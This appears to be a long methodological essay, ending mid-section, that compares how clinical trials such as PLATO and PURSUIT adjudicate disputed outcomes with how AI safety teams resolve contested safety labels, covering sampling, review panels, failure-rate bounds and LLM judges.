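PLATO compared two anti-clotting drugs, AstraZeneca's ticagrelor and the older clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients with a heart attack or chest pain that threatened one. In its 2009 report, 9.8 percent of patients on ticagrelor had a heart attack or stroke or died of a vascular cause within a year, compared with 11.7 percent on clopidogrel. A 51-member committee had reviewed more than 10,000 events. Mahaffey chaired it with Claes Held, who wrote the 2018 review of endpoint committees. AstraZeneca described the committee as independent of the company and of the site doctors.

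In *Doubts over landmark heart drug trial*, an investigation for *The BMJ*, Doshi (2024) compared the heart attack counts before and after review, using records from the FDA, which approved ticagrelor in 2011. The site doctors had recorded heart attacks in 504 patients on ticagrelor and 548 on clopidogrel. After review, the count was still 504 on ticagrelor but had risen to 593 on clopidogrel. Victor Serebruany, a platelet researcher at Johns Hopkins University, had made the same point in a lawsuit against AstraZeneca in 2012.

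*Ticagrelor effects on myocardial infarction and the impact of event adjudication*, by the trial's own researchers, reports a hazard ratio for heart attack of 0.84 with the committee's labels (confidence interval 0.75 to 0.95) and 0.88 with the site doctors' labels (0.78 to 1.00). The drug's estimated benefit hardly changed, but it was statistically significant only with the committee's labels.

| Heart attacks in PLATO | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Difference |
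|---|---|---|---|
| FDA records, site doctors | 504 | 548 | 44 |
| FDA records, committee | 504 | 593 | 89 |
| Trial researchers, site doctors | 580 | 618 | 38 |
| Trial researchers, committee | 610 | 689 | 79 |

According to the trial's researchers, the committee's two pairs of numbers differ because 504 and 593 include only the attacks that contributed to the main outcome, while 610 and 689 include all attacks. The FDA's site counts may be limited in the same way and the researchers' site counts not, but neither the FDA nor the researchers say so, so the difference between the two sets of site counts remains unexplained.

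The imbalance exists whichever set of figures is right. By the trial researchers' own numbers, review added a net 30 attacks among patients on ticagrelor and 71 among those on clopidogrel. A committee that finds missed attacks should find more of them in the group that has more attacks, but the clopidogrel group had only 7 percent more by the site doctors' count. These are also net figures, so an unchanged total of 504 could mean that the committee changed nothing, or that it added 60 attacks in the ticagrelor group and rejected 60 others.

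A wider gap between two groups isn't in itself a sign of bias. In *Central adjudication of myocardial infarction in outcome-driven clinical trials* (2012), Serebruany and a colleague pointed out that review also doubled the gap in TRITON, a trial of prasugrel, from 72 heart attacks to 145. But TRITON's hazard ratio was 0.76 before and after review, because review had found more attacks in both groups in about the same proportion, as one would expect from a fair committee that searched more broadly. PLATO's hazard ratio did change, from 0.94 to 0.84 according to that paper, or from 0.88 to 0.84 according to the trial's researchers.

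Doshi also found that the committee's members never resolved a "major" disagreement over the cause of 20 deaths, 17 of them in patients on clopidogrel. In six of the 20, the recorded cause changed whether the death counted towards the main outcome, and all six changes favoured ticagrelor. If each change had been equally likely to favour either drug, all six would have favoured the same one about one time in 32. But critics had been searching PLATO's records for anomalies for over a decade, and anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some unusual ones.

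Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) used a fuller set of the FDA's records in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*. One co-author, Thomas Marciniak, had reviewed ticagrelor for the FDA and advised against approving it. The committee and the site doctors differed on 211 of the 1,878 events in the main outcome. The committee's ruling favoured ticagrelor in 139 of these and clopidogrel in 72.

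The statistics in that paper are unreliable. It gives an estimate of 2.31 for heart attacks with a confidence interval from 2.79 to 43.94, and an estimate of 1.37 for strokes with an interval from 2.66 to 63.28. A confidence interval has to contain its own estimate, so both results must be wrong. The paper also puts the odds of the rulings splitting 139 to 72 by chance at one in 485 trillion, but if each of the 211 rulings had been equally likely to favour either drug, a split at least that wide would occur about once in 200,000 trials.

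Even that figure may exaggerate the imbalance. The 1,878 events seem to be those the committee finally accepted. If so, the 211 include attacks and deaths it added but none it removed. If it also removed more events from the clopidogrel group, the true imbalance would be smaller. Across all 10,704 reviewed events, including bleeding, the disagreements were nearly even, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel. But a reviewer biased towards ticagrelor might have cared only about the main outcome, so the nearly even split doesn't rule out bias on the committee.

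Serebruany and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof the reviewers knew who was taking which drug. Some reviewers could have guessed, since ticagrelor causes more breathlessness and bleeding and a patient's file might mention either, but nobody has shown that any did. Mahaffey and Harrington, who later co-chaired PLATO, reported that their committee's rulings in PURSUIT halved a new drug's measured benefit. Their results evidently don't always suit the manufacturer, but that doesn't show what PLATO's reviewers knew.

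The US justice department opened an inquiry into PLATO in 2013 and closed it in August 2014. In a response to The BMJ's *US lawyers investigate trial that secured license for AstraZeneca’s antiplatelet drug* (2013), PLATO's leaders, whose institutions had received grants from AstraZeneca, said the decision should "remove any remaining doubts" about the results. A spokesperson told Doshi that the allegations "lacked sufficient merit" for the government to join Serebruany's lawsuit. The closure counts in the trial's favour, because the department could demand documents that outside critics couldn't. But the department was deciding whether to go to court, and there is no sign that it had doctors relabel the heart attacks.

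Later deaths partly settled the matter in PURSUIT, but there would probably be too few to help here. If the committee had been too ready to add attacks on clopidogrel, patients with those added attacks should have done better afterwards than patients with added attacks on ticagrelor. None of the papers on either side reports this comparison. At PURSUIT's death rate, 71 added attacks would be followed by about four later deaths and 30 by about two. A new blinded panel could learn more by rereading the files on both the added and the rejected events.

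The total number of deaths offers another check, because it doesn't depend on anyone's ruling about the cause. Fewer patients died on ticagrelor (4.5 percent) than on clopidogrel (5.9 percent). Doshi found problems with the death data too. The published report counted 905 deaths, while an internal company report counted 983. The published count left out 33 deaths that occurred after the follow-up period and 45 that came to light after the patients had withdrawn consent. A doctor at one site in South East Asia was almost certain that no PLATO patient had died there, but the FDA's data listed four deaths. Comparing site labels with committee labels can't reveal errors like these, because both rely on the same records.

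### Later outcomes for AI safety labels

No AI safety team appears to have published a comparison like PURSUIT's, in which contested labels are checked against a later outcome. Mao and colleagues come close when they run an agent's accounting software to see whether its totals are still correct. But their third expert decided whether the agent had accepted false blame, and running the software can't show whether that decision was right. The suicide-risk benchmarks compare their ratings with clinicians' opinions, so they can't show whether the clinicians were right.

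The most obvious outcome is harm to the user, which could test a label that describes the user's state, such as "possibly suicidal". With users' consent, a company could ask them a month later what they had meant, or whether they had been thinking of suicide at the time. The man whose girlfriend had moved out could then say which labeller had understood him. People in the worst trouble may be the least likely to answer, so the company must not treat a missing answer as proof that somebody was well, just as missing hospital notes do not rule out heart failure.

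Harm is a much weaker test of whether the chatbot's reply was unsafe. A user in despair is more likely to come to harm whatever the chatbot says, just as a patient in hospital is more likely to die whatever the diagnosis. A good reply can also prevent the harm that would have confirmed the crisis label. If 1 percent of users came to serious harm after a safe reply and 2 percent after an unsafe one, a team would need about 2,300 users in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and few evaluations have that many contested replies.

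Incident reports, such as complaints, news stories and lawsuits, are easier to collect and are most useful for finding missed failures. If a reply that everyone had labelled safe turns up in a credible report of harm, the team should look at it again. The absence of a report proves very little, because most users who come to harm never tell the company, and a widely used model will get more reports than an obscure one. The experts also have to label the conversation before they hear about the incident. Otherwise a reviewer who knows the user died may call the reply unsafe for that reason, like the site doctors who wrote "heart attack" after a sudden death.

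For dangerous technical help, a team can produce the outcome itself by testing whether the reply works. Suppose labellers and a security engineer have judged several hundred programs that a chatbot wrote in response to suspicious requests. The team sorts the programs into four groups by who called them unsafe, as in PURSUIT, and testers who haven't seen the labels run 60 from each group in a sealed environment. Of the programs that everyone called unsafe, 45 carry out the attack, compared with 3 of those that everyone called safe. If 36 of the programs that only the engineer called unsafe work, the engineer has found real dangers that the labellers missed. If 30 of the programs that only the labellers called unsafe work, the engineer was wrong to overrule the labellers on half of them.

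This test avoids PURSUIT's problem of having too few deaths, because the team can choose how many programs to run in each group. Such a test is far harder in chemistry or biology, where nobody should make a weapon to check the instructions. Testers could try the harmless steps individually or compare the instructions with results that specialists already know, but both checks would still rely partly on expert opinion.

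A working program may still be safe under the policy, for instance if it does only what a standard teaching exercise does. A policy may also forbid attack instructions even if a mistake stops them from working. Running the program tests only whether a reply would help an attacker, so the team has to decide beforehand whether "unsafe" means helpful to an attacker or against the policy.

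## Which conversations are sent for review

In the PURSUIT trial, a computer search let the committee add heart attacks that no site doctor had reported. AI safety teams usually send an expert only the labels on which people disagree, so the expert can't correct wrong labels that people agreed on.

### How many labels need a ruling

*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested whether chatbots keep withholding medication advice from seriously ill users who say they will treat themselves. In each of 500 scripted scenarios, the user asks for a medicine and then tries twice more from another angle, such as by asking what a doctor would usually prescribe. Eight models wrote 12,000 replies, and GPT-4o labelled each one safe, unsafe or "leaky". A leaky reply reveals relevant information about medicines but doesn't recommend one, give a dose or help the user obtain it.

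Two physicians independently labelled 1,200 of these replies, from 400 randomly chosen conversations, without knowing which model wrote each reply or how GPT-4o had labelled it. They agreed on 1,106 replies (92.2 percent). Of the 94 disputes, 69 involved the leaky category and 25 were between safe and unsafe. At least one physician labelled 102 of the replies leaky, but both agreed on that label for only 33 of them.

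GPT-4o also did worst on leaky replies. Its F1 score was 0.977 for safe replies, 0.946 for unsafe ones and 0.583 for leaky ones. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that a judge finds with the share of its labels for that category that are right, and a perfect score is 1. The low score for leaky replies may partly reflect disagreement among the physicians whose labels served as the reference. Of their 48 final leaky labels, 15 came from settling disputes, compared with 10 of the 570 safe labels.

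The physicians resolved their disputes together, with these results:

| The physicians' original labels | Replies | Ruled safe | Ruled leaky | Ruled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky and unsafe | 33 | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Safe and leaky | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Safe and unsafe | 25 | 7 | 1 | 17 |

In 22 cases, one physician had labeled the reply "safe" and the other "leaky", but together they decided it was "unsafe", a label neither had first chosen. After the review, 582 replies counted as unsafe, although neither physician could have labeled more than 571 that way alone. The review therefore applied the rubric more strictly than either physician had at first.

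Other teams needed fewer rulings. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied whether models refuse harmful requests when part of the request is in Chinese or Spanish. Two people labelled 185 replies, drawn at random from 6,830, for whether the model refused and whether it gave unsafe help. They disagreed on two refusal labels and one unsafe-help label, and two more unsafe-help labels were marked "uncertain". The researchers themselves settled these five labels, which concerned four replies.

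For their tutoring benchmark, Hazra and colleagues asked crowd workers whether 3,600 test items posed the intended risk to learning. Three workers judged each item and could answer yes, no or unsure. A senior researcher ruled only when all three gave different answers, which happened for 152 items (4.2 percent). More items than that were contested, but a majority vote settled every two-to-one split. These labels describe the test items, not the tutors' behaviour. Two doctoral students separately labelled a sample of tutors' replies, agreeing with a kappa of 0.76, but Hazra and colleagues don't report how many of those labels were in dispute.

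### The most that rulings can change

A simple bound shows how much these disputes could matter. If *a* is the share of conversations that everybody labelled unsafe and *c* is the share that needed a ruling, then:

*a* ≤ failure rate ≤ *a* + *c*

The failure rate equals *a* if the expert calls every contested conversation safe, and *a* + *c* if the expert calls them all unsafe. Rulings on 4 percent of labels can therefore move the rate by at most 4 percentage points, so the rate in the earlier test of 200 conversations had to lie between 5 and 9 percent.

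| What people labelled | Labels that needed a ruling | Largest possible change | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication replies: unsafe | 94 of 1,200 | 7.8 points | 48.5% |
| Partly translated requests: refused | 2 of 185 | 1.1 points | 88.6% |
| Partly translated requests: unsafe help | 3 of 185 | 1.6 points | 8.1% |
| Tutoring items: pose the intended risk | 152 of 3,600 | 4.2 points | 84.7% |

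Jamil and Schmitt's physicians agreed that 513 replies were unsafe, so rulings on the disputed replies could have put the final share of unsafe replies anywhere from 42.8 to 50.6 percent.

The bound holds only for replies, the unit that people labelled. The main result in *TAF-MED* is the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, and the 94 disputed replies could belong to as many as 94 of the 400 conversations. The rulings could therefore have moved that share by up to 23.5 points. The real change was probably much smaller, because the physicians' first labels already agreed on whether there was an unsafe reply in 388 conversations. But the rulings could have changed the result for more than the other 12, because some replies were ruled unsafe when neither physician had labelled them unsafe.

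Review can also change the gap between two models by more than it changes either model's rate. If *c* is 4 percent for both models and every ruling goes against one and in favour of the other, the gap changes by 8 points. A blinded expert is unlikely to rule so unevenly, but a team that can't exclude that possibility should use the larger figure.

A change of a few percentage points matters less when the measured difference is large. Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points more often when the instruction (for example, "write a script") was in Spanish than when the harmful content was in Spanish. If people disputed about 1 percent of all refusal labels, as they did in the audited sample, rulings on those labels could change that difference by only about 2 points.

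When failures are rare, even a bound of less than one percentage point can be too wide. Zhou and colleagues had two automated judges label 2,691 replies from GPT-5.4-mini. One judge marked 5 replies as unsafe and the other marked 19, but they agreed on only one of these. Although the 22 disputed replies are only 0.8 percent of the total, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.85 percent depending on the rulings, a more than twentyfold range. A few percentage points also matter when a company has promised to keep its failure rate below a fixed limit, or when two models have similar rates.

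Some of the largest changes come from whether leaky replies count as failures, which a team has to decide in its rubric rather than case by case. When Jamil and Schmitt counted them as failures, the share of conversations with a failure rose from 71.6 to 78.7 percent, and for GPT-5.4 it rose from 74.2 to 87.4 percent.

### Errors that nobody disputes

The rulings can change the failure rate by no more than the bound, but the rate can be wrong by more than that, because people also agree on wrong labels. Researchers who evaluate medical tests have argued about this problem since the 1990s. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, describe discrepant analysis, in which a laboratory runs a new test and an established one on every sample, then uses a third test only where the two disagree. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*,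 criticised the method in *The Lancet* after many researchers had used it to estimate the accuracy of DNA tests for chlamydia.

An AI team does the same when it compares an automated judge with a human labeller and sends only their disagreements to an expert. Suppose they label 1,000 conversations as safe or unsafe:

| Labeller and judge | Conversations | Judge's label is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, and both are right | 890 | 890 |
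| Agree, and both are wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Disagree, and the judge is right | 50 | 50 |
| Disagree, and the labeller is right | 30 | 0 |

Before the review, the team uses the labeller's answers as the reference. The judge matches 920 of the 1,000 answers, so its measured accuracy is 92 percent. The expert then reviews the 80 disputes, gets them all right and sides with the judge in 50. The judge now matches the reference on 970 conversations, so its measured accuracy is 97 percent. But it was right about only 940, so its true accuracy is 94 percent. The extra three points come from the 30 conversations that the judge and the labeller both got wrong and the expert never saw.

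Reviewing the disputes can't lower the judge's score, because every dispute already counts against the judge. Even an expert who tossed a coin for each of the 80 disputes would raise the score from 92 to about 96 percent. The labeller's score rises too, from 92 to 95 percent, although the labeller's true accuracy is 92 percent. A team that reports a higher score "after expert review" has therefore not shown that its judge is accurate.

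Regulators and methodologists advise against relying on this method. An appendix to FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example of the method and its problems. An FDA draft called the method inadequate, on its own, for evaluating a new test against an imperfect standard, according to *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, an article in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, found that the method produces biased estimates and is typically not recommended.

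Laboratories still use this method. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes how researchers retested 62 results on which a new meningitis test and the comparison methods disagreed. Retesting left 34 of these unresolved but still raised the new test's agreement with positive results to 95.3 percent. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handles disagreements better. It reports what researchers found when they investigated them, but doesn't use those findings to recalculate the test's performance.

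The bias can be worse if the deciding test resembles the new one. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* covers four studies that used one DNA-copying test to resolve disagreements between another and the standard method. As expected, the deciding test generally agreed with the new test when only the new test was positive. When only the standard method was positive, the deciding test more often agreed with the standard method, so the resemblance didn't determine every result. An AI team runs a similar risk when it uses a language model to resolve disagreements between other language models, as in *Who Judges the Judges?*.

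Shared errors are probably common in safety labels too. Zhou and colleagues checked both of their main judges against the 185 human reference labels for unsafe help. One judge was wrong on 7 replies and the other on 8, about 4 percent each, and nearly all of these errors were false alarms. But the judges disagreed on fewer than 2 percent of the replies from Gemini and DeepSeek, two of the four models in the study. If they disagreed about as rarely in the audited sample, they made most of their errors on the same replies, and a team that reviewed only their disagreements would have left those errors in the data.

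In *TAF-MED*, the physicians ruled that 22 replies were unsafe after first disagreeing over whether they were safe or leaky. Both physicians had therefore been too lenient at first, by their own later standard. They may have been just as lenient on some of the 593 replies that they agreed were safe or leaky, which nobody had a reason to read again.

### A random sample of the agreed labels

The remedy is to have the expert review some of the agreed conversations as well, chosen at random. In the example, the expert could review all 80 disputes and 184 of the 920 agreed conversations, or one in five. If the sample is typical, 6 of the 184 labels will be wrong. Each of these stands for five conversations, so the team estimates 6 × 5 = 30 errors among the 920. The judge's accuracy is then:

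(920 − 30 + 50) / 1,000 = 94 percent

The judge is right about 228 of the 264 conversations the expert reviewed (178 agreed and 50 disputed), or 86 percent. This figure is too low because the expert reviewed every disputed conversation but only a fifth of the agreed ones, so the team must weight each reviewed conversation by one divided by its chance of being selected. Here, a disputed conversation counts once and an agreed one counts five times.

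The estimate is also uncertain because it rests on only 6 errors in 184. The true share of wrong agreed labels could plausibly be from about 1 to 7 percent, which would put the judge's accuracy between about 91 and 96 percent. That whole range is below 97 percent, so the 97 percent figure is probably too high.

The expert shouldn't know which conversations were disputed or how anyone labelled them. An expert who knows that two people agreed may accept their label without checking it carefully, just as the committee in ADVANCE may have leaned towards the site doctor's diagnosis. The team can shuffle the disputed and agreed conversations together and remove the labels.

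To correct a failure rate, the team should sample the agreed "safe" and agreed "unsafe" labels separately. Suppose the 920 agreed labels consist of 880 "safe" and 40 "unsafe", and that the 30 shared errors are 24 missed failures and 6 false alarms. The expert reviews all 40 "unsafe" labels and finds the 6 false alarms, then reviews 220 of the 880 "safe" labels, or one in four, and finds 6 missed failures, which stand for 24. If the expert also ruled that 30 of the disputed conversations were unsafe, the failure rate is:

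(40 − 6 + 30 + 24) / 1,000 = 8.8 percent

A team that had reviewed only the disputes would have published (40 + 30) / 1,000, or 7.0 percent.

Jamil and Schmitt's data allow a correction like this because their physicians labelled a random sample, not just the replies that were difficult for GPT-4o. GPT-4o flagged an unsafe reply in 264 of the 400 audited conversations. The physicians disagreed with 4 of these labels and found an unsafe reply in 22 of the other 136 conversations. Applying the same proportions to all 4,000 conversations raises the share with an unsafe reply from 71.6 percent to about 75 percent, give or take 2 points.

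The physicians' figure for the 400 conversations is lower, at 70.5 percent, but its margin of error is more than 4 points. By chance, GPT-4o called a smaller share of the sample unsafe (66.0 percent) than of all the conversations (71.6 percent). Combining the judge's 4,000 labels with the physicians' 400 corrects for this difference and gives a more precise estimate than the physicians' labels alone.

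The same sample is too small to correct each model's results separately. GPT-4o missed an unsafe reply in 5 of the 46 DeepSeek conversations where the physicians found one. In the Llama conversations, GPT-4o missed one and raised one false alarm. As a result, GPT-4o found one more unsafe conversation for Llama than for DeepSeek (42 against 41, out of 50 each), while the physicians found four fewer (42 against 46). GPT-4o may be more likely to miss unsafe replies from DeepSeek, but there are too few labels to establish that.

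The direction of a judge's errors also differs between studies. GPT-4o missed failures in the medication conversations, whereas the main judge in the translation study raised false alarms, marking 20 of the 185 audited replies as unsafe when the reference had 15. A team therefore can't reuse another team's correction and has to audit its own judge on its own conversations.

Reviewing a random sample can still leave the ground truth biased. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found several modified versions of discrepant analysis that recheck some of the agreed results, but concluded that it was still unclear whether these versions remove enough of the bias. The expert may also make the same mistakes as the first labellers, and will then confirm their wrong labels however many the team samples.

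### Reviewing everything only if a sample shows bias

Cancer researchers have proposed using such a sample to decide whether a full review is necessary. In *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology*, the central radiologists first read only some patients' scans. The researchers divide the central readers' hazard ratio by the site doctors', the reverse of the ratio in the earlier table of cancer trials. If the result passes a threshold set in advance, the radiologists read everyone's scans. Otherwise, the review stops and the trial keeps the site doctors' labels.

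The researchers adapted the threshold from rules for stopping a trial early when a treatment is unlikely to succeed. They designed it so that the sample will probably reveal a large bias, and probably won't lead to a full review if there is no bias. They tried it on data from one completed colorectal cancer trial, which shows how the method works but not how often it would lead to the wrong choice in other trials.

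An AI team can use the same two steps, but it should test the figure it plans to publish. As in the cancer trials, passing a test based on a ratio would support a ranking but not a claim such as "below 2 percent".

Suppose a company claims that fewer than 2 percent of replies are unsafe, after its labellers mark 150 of 10,000 as unsafe, a rate of 1.5 percent. The claim is false if the labellers missed 50 or more unsafe replies among the other 9,850. An expert reads 600 of those, chosen at random. If the expert finds none that are unsafe, the company can stop the review, with 95 percent confidence that the labellers missed no more than about 49, which would put the rate just under 2 percent. If the expert finds even one, the company has to review more.

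This plan will sometimes lead to unnecessary work. If the labellers had missed only 10 failures, the true rate would be 1.6 percent and the claim would be correct, but the sample would have about a 45 percent chance of containing at least one of the missed failures. The company could reduce the risk of unnecessary work by starting with a larger sample and allowing one or two missed failures. It has to choose the sample size and the number allowed beforehand, because after seeing the result it will be tempted to accept a few missed failures.

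### How large a sample has to be

The 600 in this example comes from a rule of thumb. If an expert checks *n* randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, the expert can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, the expert has to check a number of labels equal to about three divided by the error rate. Estimating how common the errors are takes about five times as many labels.

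| Agreed labels that are wrong | Sample with a 95% chance of containing an error | Sample that estimates the rate to within half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | 59 | about 290 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 15,000 |

At ten minutes per conversation, an expert needs about 50 hours to check 299 conversations and about 500 hours to check 2,995. A small evaluation may not have that many, so the expert can read them all. In a large one, a team has time to find out whether 1 percent of its agreed labels are wrong, but seldom whether 0.1 percent are.

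The team can find more errors for the same effort by sampling most heavily where it expects them, as PURSUIT's computer search did. For example, it might have 10,000 replies that everybody labelled safe, 1,000 of which name a drug. The expert reads 500 of those 1,000 and finds 20 failures, for an estimated 40 in that group. The expert also reads 300 of the other 9,000 and finds one failure, for an estimated 30. The total estimate is 70 missed failures, and almost half of it comes from a single reply. The team should publish the uncertainty along with the estimate, and shouldn't skip the 9,000 just because they look harmless.

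A judge's stated confidence is a convenient way to choose which labels to check, but it may be unreliable. GPT-4o reported its confidence for every label in *TAF-MED*, but Jamil and Schmitt didn't use it to filter the replies because nobody had tested whether it matched the judge's accuracy. A team that relies on confidence should still check a sample of the high-confidence labels, since a judge that misinterprets a rule may report complete confidence in the labels it gets wrong.

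When labelling errors are very rare, the expert's own mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose 1 in 1,000 replies that labellers agreed were safe is actually unsafe, and the expert wrongly overturns 1 in 200 correct labels. In a sample of 3,000, the expert will find about 3 real failures and raise about 15 false alarms, so the team will think its labellers missed six times as many failures as they did. For each of these 18 replies, the expert should quote the passage they judged unsafe, and somebody else should reread the replies before the team extrapolates from them. The second reader should see them mixed with replies that the expert left as safe, because rereading only the overturned labels would repeat the original mistake.

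## One senior reviewer, a panel or a discussion

Once a team has decided which conversations to send for review, it has to decide who rules on them and how. Medicine has used endpoint committees for decades, but Held complained in 2018 that researchers had done little to test different ways of adjudicating against one another. Much of the case for any one method therefore rests on arithmetic and simulation.

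| Procedure | How it works |
|---|---|
| One senior ruling | A single expert reads the contested conversation and decides |
| Third reader | Two reviewers label it independently, and a third decides if they differ |
| Independent majority | Three or more reviewers label it without conferring, and the larger side wins |
| Discussion to consensus | Reviewers label it alone, then talk until they agree |
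| Casting vote | A panel votes, and its chair decides any tie |

For a yes-or-no label, using a third reader only when the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority of three, provided the third reader doesn't know how the others voted. It also takes less work. In the stroke trial described in *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee*, two reviewers scored all 500 patients and needed a third for only 75, so the committee made 1,075 readings instead of 1,500. The results can differ when the third reader sees the earlier verdicts, as the third expert did in the study by Mao and colleagues.

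Real protocols often combine several methods. *Adjudication of a primary trial outcome* (Cook, Deane and colleagues, 2024) describes one from a trial of an acid-blocking drug meant to prevent serious stomach bleeding in intensive care patients. One adjudicator and a colleague chosen at random from the committee both read every suspected bleed. Neither knows the drug, the hospital or the other's verdict. If they differ, they discuss the case by video. If they still differ, a third adjudicator reads it without knowing their verdicts and decides. If the third agrees with neither, all three discuss the case before the third makes the final decision.

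The committee first practised on 20 cases. Its members agreed on the main outcome in 80 percent of the second ten, then returned to the first ten and agreed on all of them. That perfect score is weak evidence of how they would do on new cases, because they had already discussed those ten at an earlier meeting. Even on ten new cases, a perfect score would be compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 74 percent.

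### How many reviewers a factual question needs

The question of whether a program contains a particular security flaw has a right answer. If three reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three are right in 51.2 percent of cases and exactly two are right in 38.4 percent. The majority is therefore right in 89.6 percent of cases, more often than a senior reviewer who is right in 85 percent.

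The senior reviewer is more useful as a third reader who settles disputes. Two reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time agree on the right answer in 64 percent of cases and differ in 32 percent. If the senior gets 85 percent of those disputes right, the final labels are right 91.2 percent of the time, and the senior reads only about a third of the cases. This estimate is somewhat optimistic, since disputed cases are probably harder than average for the senior too.

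A chair's casting vote adds less than it seems to. On a panel of two, the chair alone decides every label. A panel of four equally accurate members is right 89.6 percent of the time, the same as a panel of three, so the fourth reading adds no accuracy.

All these gains shrink when reviewers make the same mistakes. In the second row of the table, every reviewer gets the same 15 percent of cases wrong, perhaps because none of them has seen that kind of flaw before. Each reviewer is still right 80 percent of the time overall.

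| Chance that the verdict is right, or is the one most experts would give | 1 reviewer | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer exists, unrelated mistakes | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| Right answer exists, 15% of cases fool everyone | 80% | 84.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| No agreed answer, experts split 60 to 40 | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 73.3% |

When reviewers share that many mistakes, three of them do slightly worse than the senior reviewer alone, and adding more cannot bring the result above 85 percent.

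*A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) studied the same problem by simulation. With perfect labels, the simulated trial had an 80 percent chance of detecting a real treatment effect. When reviewers were wrong 20 percent of the time and their mistakes were weakly correlated (0.10), using three reviewers instead of one raised that chance from 40 to 56 percent. Going from five reviewers to seven added less than 4 percentage points. When the correlation was 0.90, three reviewers were no better than one.

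They conclude that a trial will rarely benefit much from more than three reviewers, partly because published agreement between reviewers usually exceeds a kappa of 0.50. That reasoning is shaky, because reviewers also agree when they are both right. Two reviewers who are each wrong 10 percent of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would have a kappa of 0.64 if half the cases were positive. To find out whether its reviewers share mistakes, a team has to give them cases with known answers. If two reviewers each get 20 of 100 wrong, they should both be wrong on about 4 by chance. If they are both wrong on 15, a third reviewer with the same training will probably add little, but one from another field may add more.

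Some trials have used larger panels anyway. *Outcome assessment for clinical trials* (Walter, Cook and colleagues, 1997) describes a lung cancer trial in which up to five adjudicators judged outcomes independently. In the table's first row, going from three reviewers to five adds at most 4.6 points of accuracy and requires up to two more readings of every case.

Teams often don't know whether their experts are more accurate than their first-line labellers. In that case, Kahan and colleagues suggest taking the majority vote of the first labeller and two experts. If the labeller is wrong 20 percent of the time and each expert 10 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong 4.6 percent of the time. With the error rates reversed, it is wrong 7.2 percent of the time, while a majority of three experts would be wrong 10.4 percent of the time. Letting an expert replace the first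 label removes this protection against experts who are less accurate than the labeller.

### When experts split 60 to 40

In the case of the man whose girlfriend had moved out, a panel can't find the right answer by voting, because nobody on it knows what he meant. Suppose 60 percent of qualified clinicians would call the chatbot's reply safe and 40 percent would call it unsafe. A single reviewer chosen at random would then call it unsafe 40 percent of the time. A panel of three, deciding by majority vote, would do so 35 percent of the time, and a panel of nine 27 percent. The larger panel reflects the majority view more reliably, but 40 percent of clinicians would still consider the reply unsafe.

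Panel size can also change the published failure rate. In a test with 100 conversations that split clinicians this way, single reviewers chosen at random for each conversation would count about 40 failures. Panels of three drawn from the same clinicians would count about 35 failures in the same replies, and panels of nine about 27. One senior reviewer who ruled on all 100 by a fixed standard might count none or all of them. Two teams therefore can't safely compare their failure rates if they settle contested labels with panels of different sizes.

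A casting vote gives one person a great deal of power over such cases, because a panel of four will tie on 35 percent of them and the chair then decides alone.

A team that has paid for nine opinions can also publish how the reviewers split. Another option in *Adjudication and Statistical Efficiency* is to ask each reviewer for a probability and use the average.

### Rank and persuasion in a discussion

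Discussion can bring out a detail that only one reviewer noticed, but it can also give the most senior person more influence than the others. Kahan and colleagues point out that if everyone follows one dominant person, the group in effect has one opinion, and its labels get worse if that person is a poor judge.

In Kahan and colleagues' simulation, discussion could change both how often reviewers were wrong and how strongly their errors were correlated. Under their assumptions, three reviewers who are each wrong 20 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.50, reach a wrong majority 18.4 percent of the time. If discussion lowers each reviewer's error rate to 19 percent but raises the correlation to 0.90, the majority is wrong slightly more often, 19 percent of the time. At that correlation, discussion helps if it lowers each reviewer's error rate to 18 percent or less. Kahan and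 colleagues didn't observe any committees, so their work doesn't show how much reviewers defer to one another in practice.

Studies of actual discussions have mixed results. In the study by Krause and colleagues, retina specialists overturned their own majority vote on 113 photographs, so the larger side didn't always win. A lone specialist may have persuaded the others by pointing to a real lesion, or because they respected that specialist most. Discussion did not bring the AI safety researchers recruited by Baig and colleagues any closer to outsiders' views.

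A team can test for deference by having everyone record a verdict before the meeting, then comparing how often the group adopts the view of an outnumbered senior reviewer and that of an outnumbered junior. Seniors may win more often because they are better judges, so the team should include some conversations with known answers. If the group is more likely to adopt a wrong verdict from an outnumbered senior than from an outnumbered junior, it is deferring to rank.

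Some precautions take almost no effort. The most junior reviewer can speak first, and all reviewers can point to the passage they based their verdict on. In the protocol by Cook and colleagues, the third adjudicator reads the case before hearing the other two, so at least one person forms an opinion outside the discussion.

### Measuring one reviewer's habits

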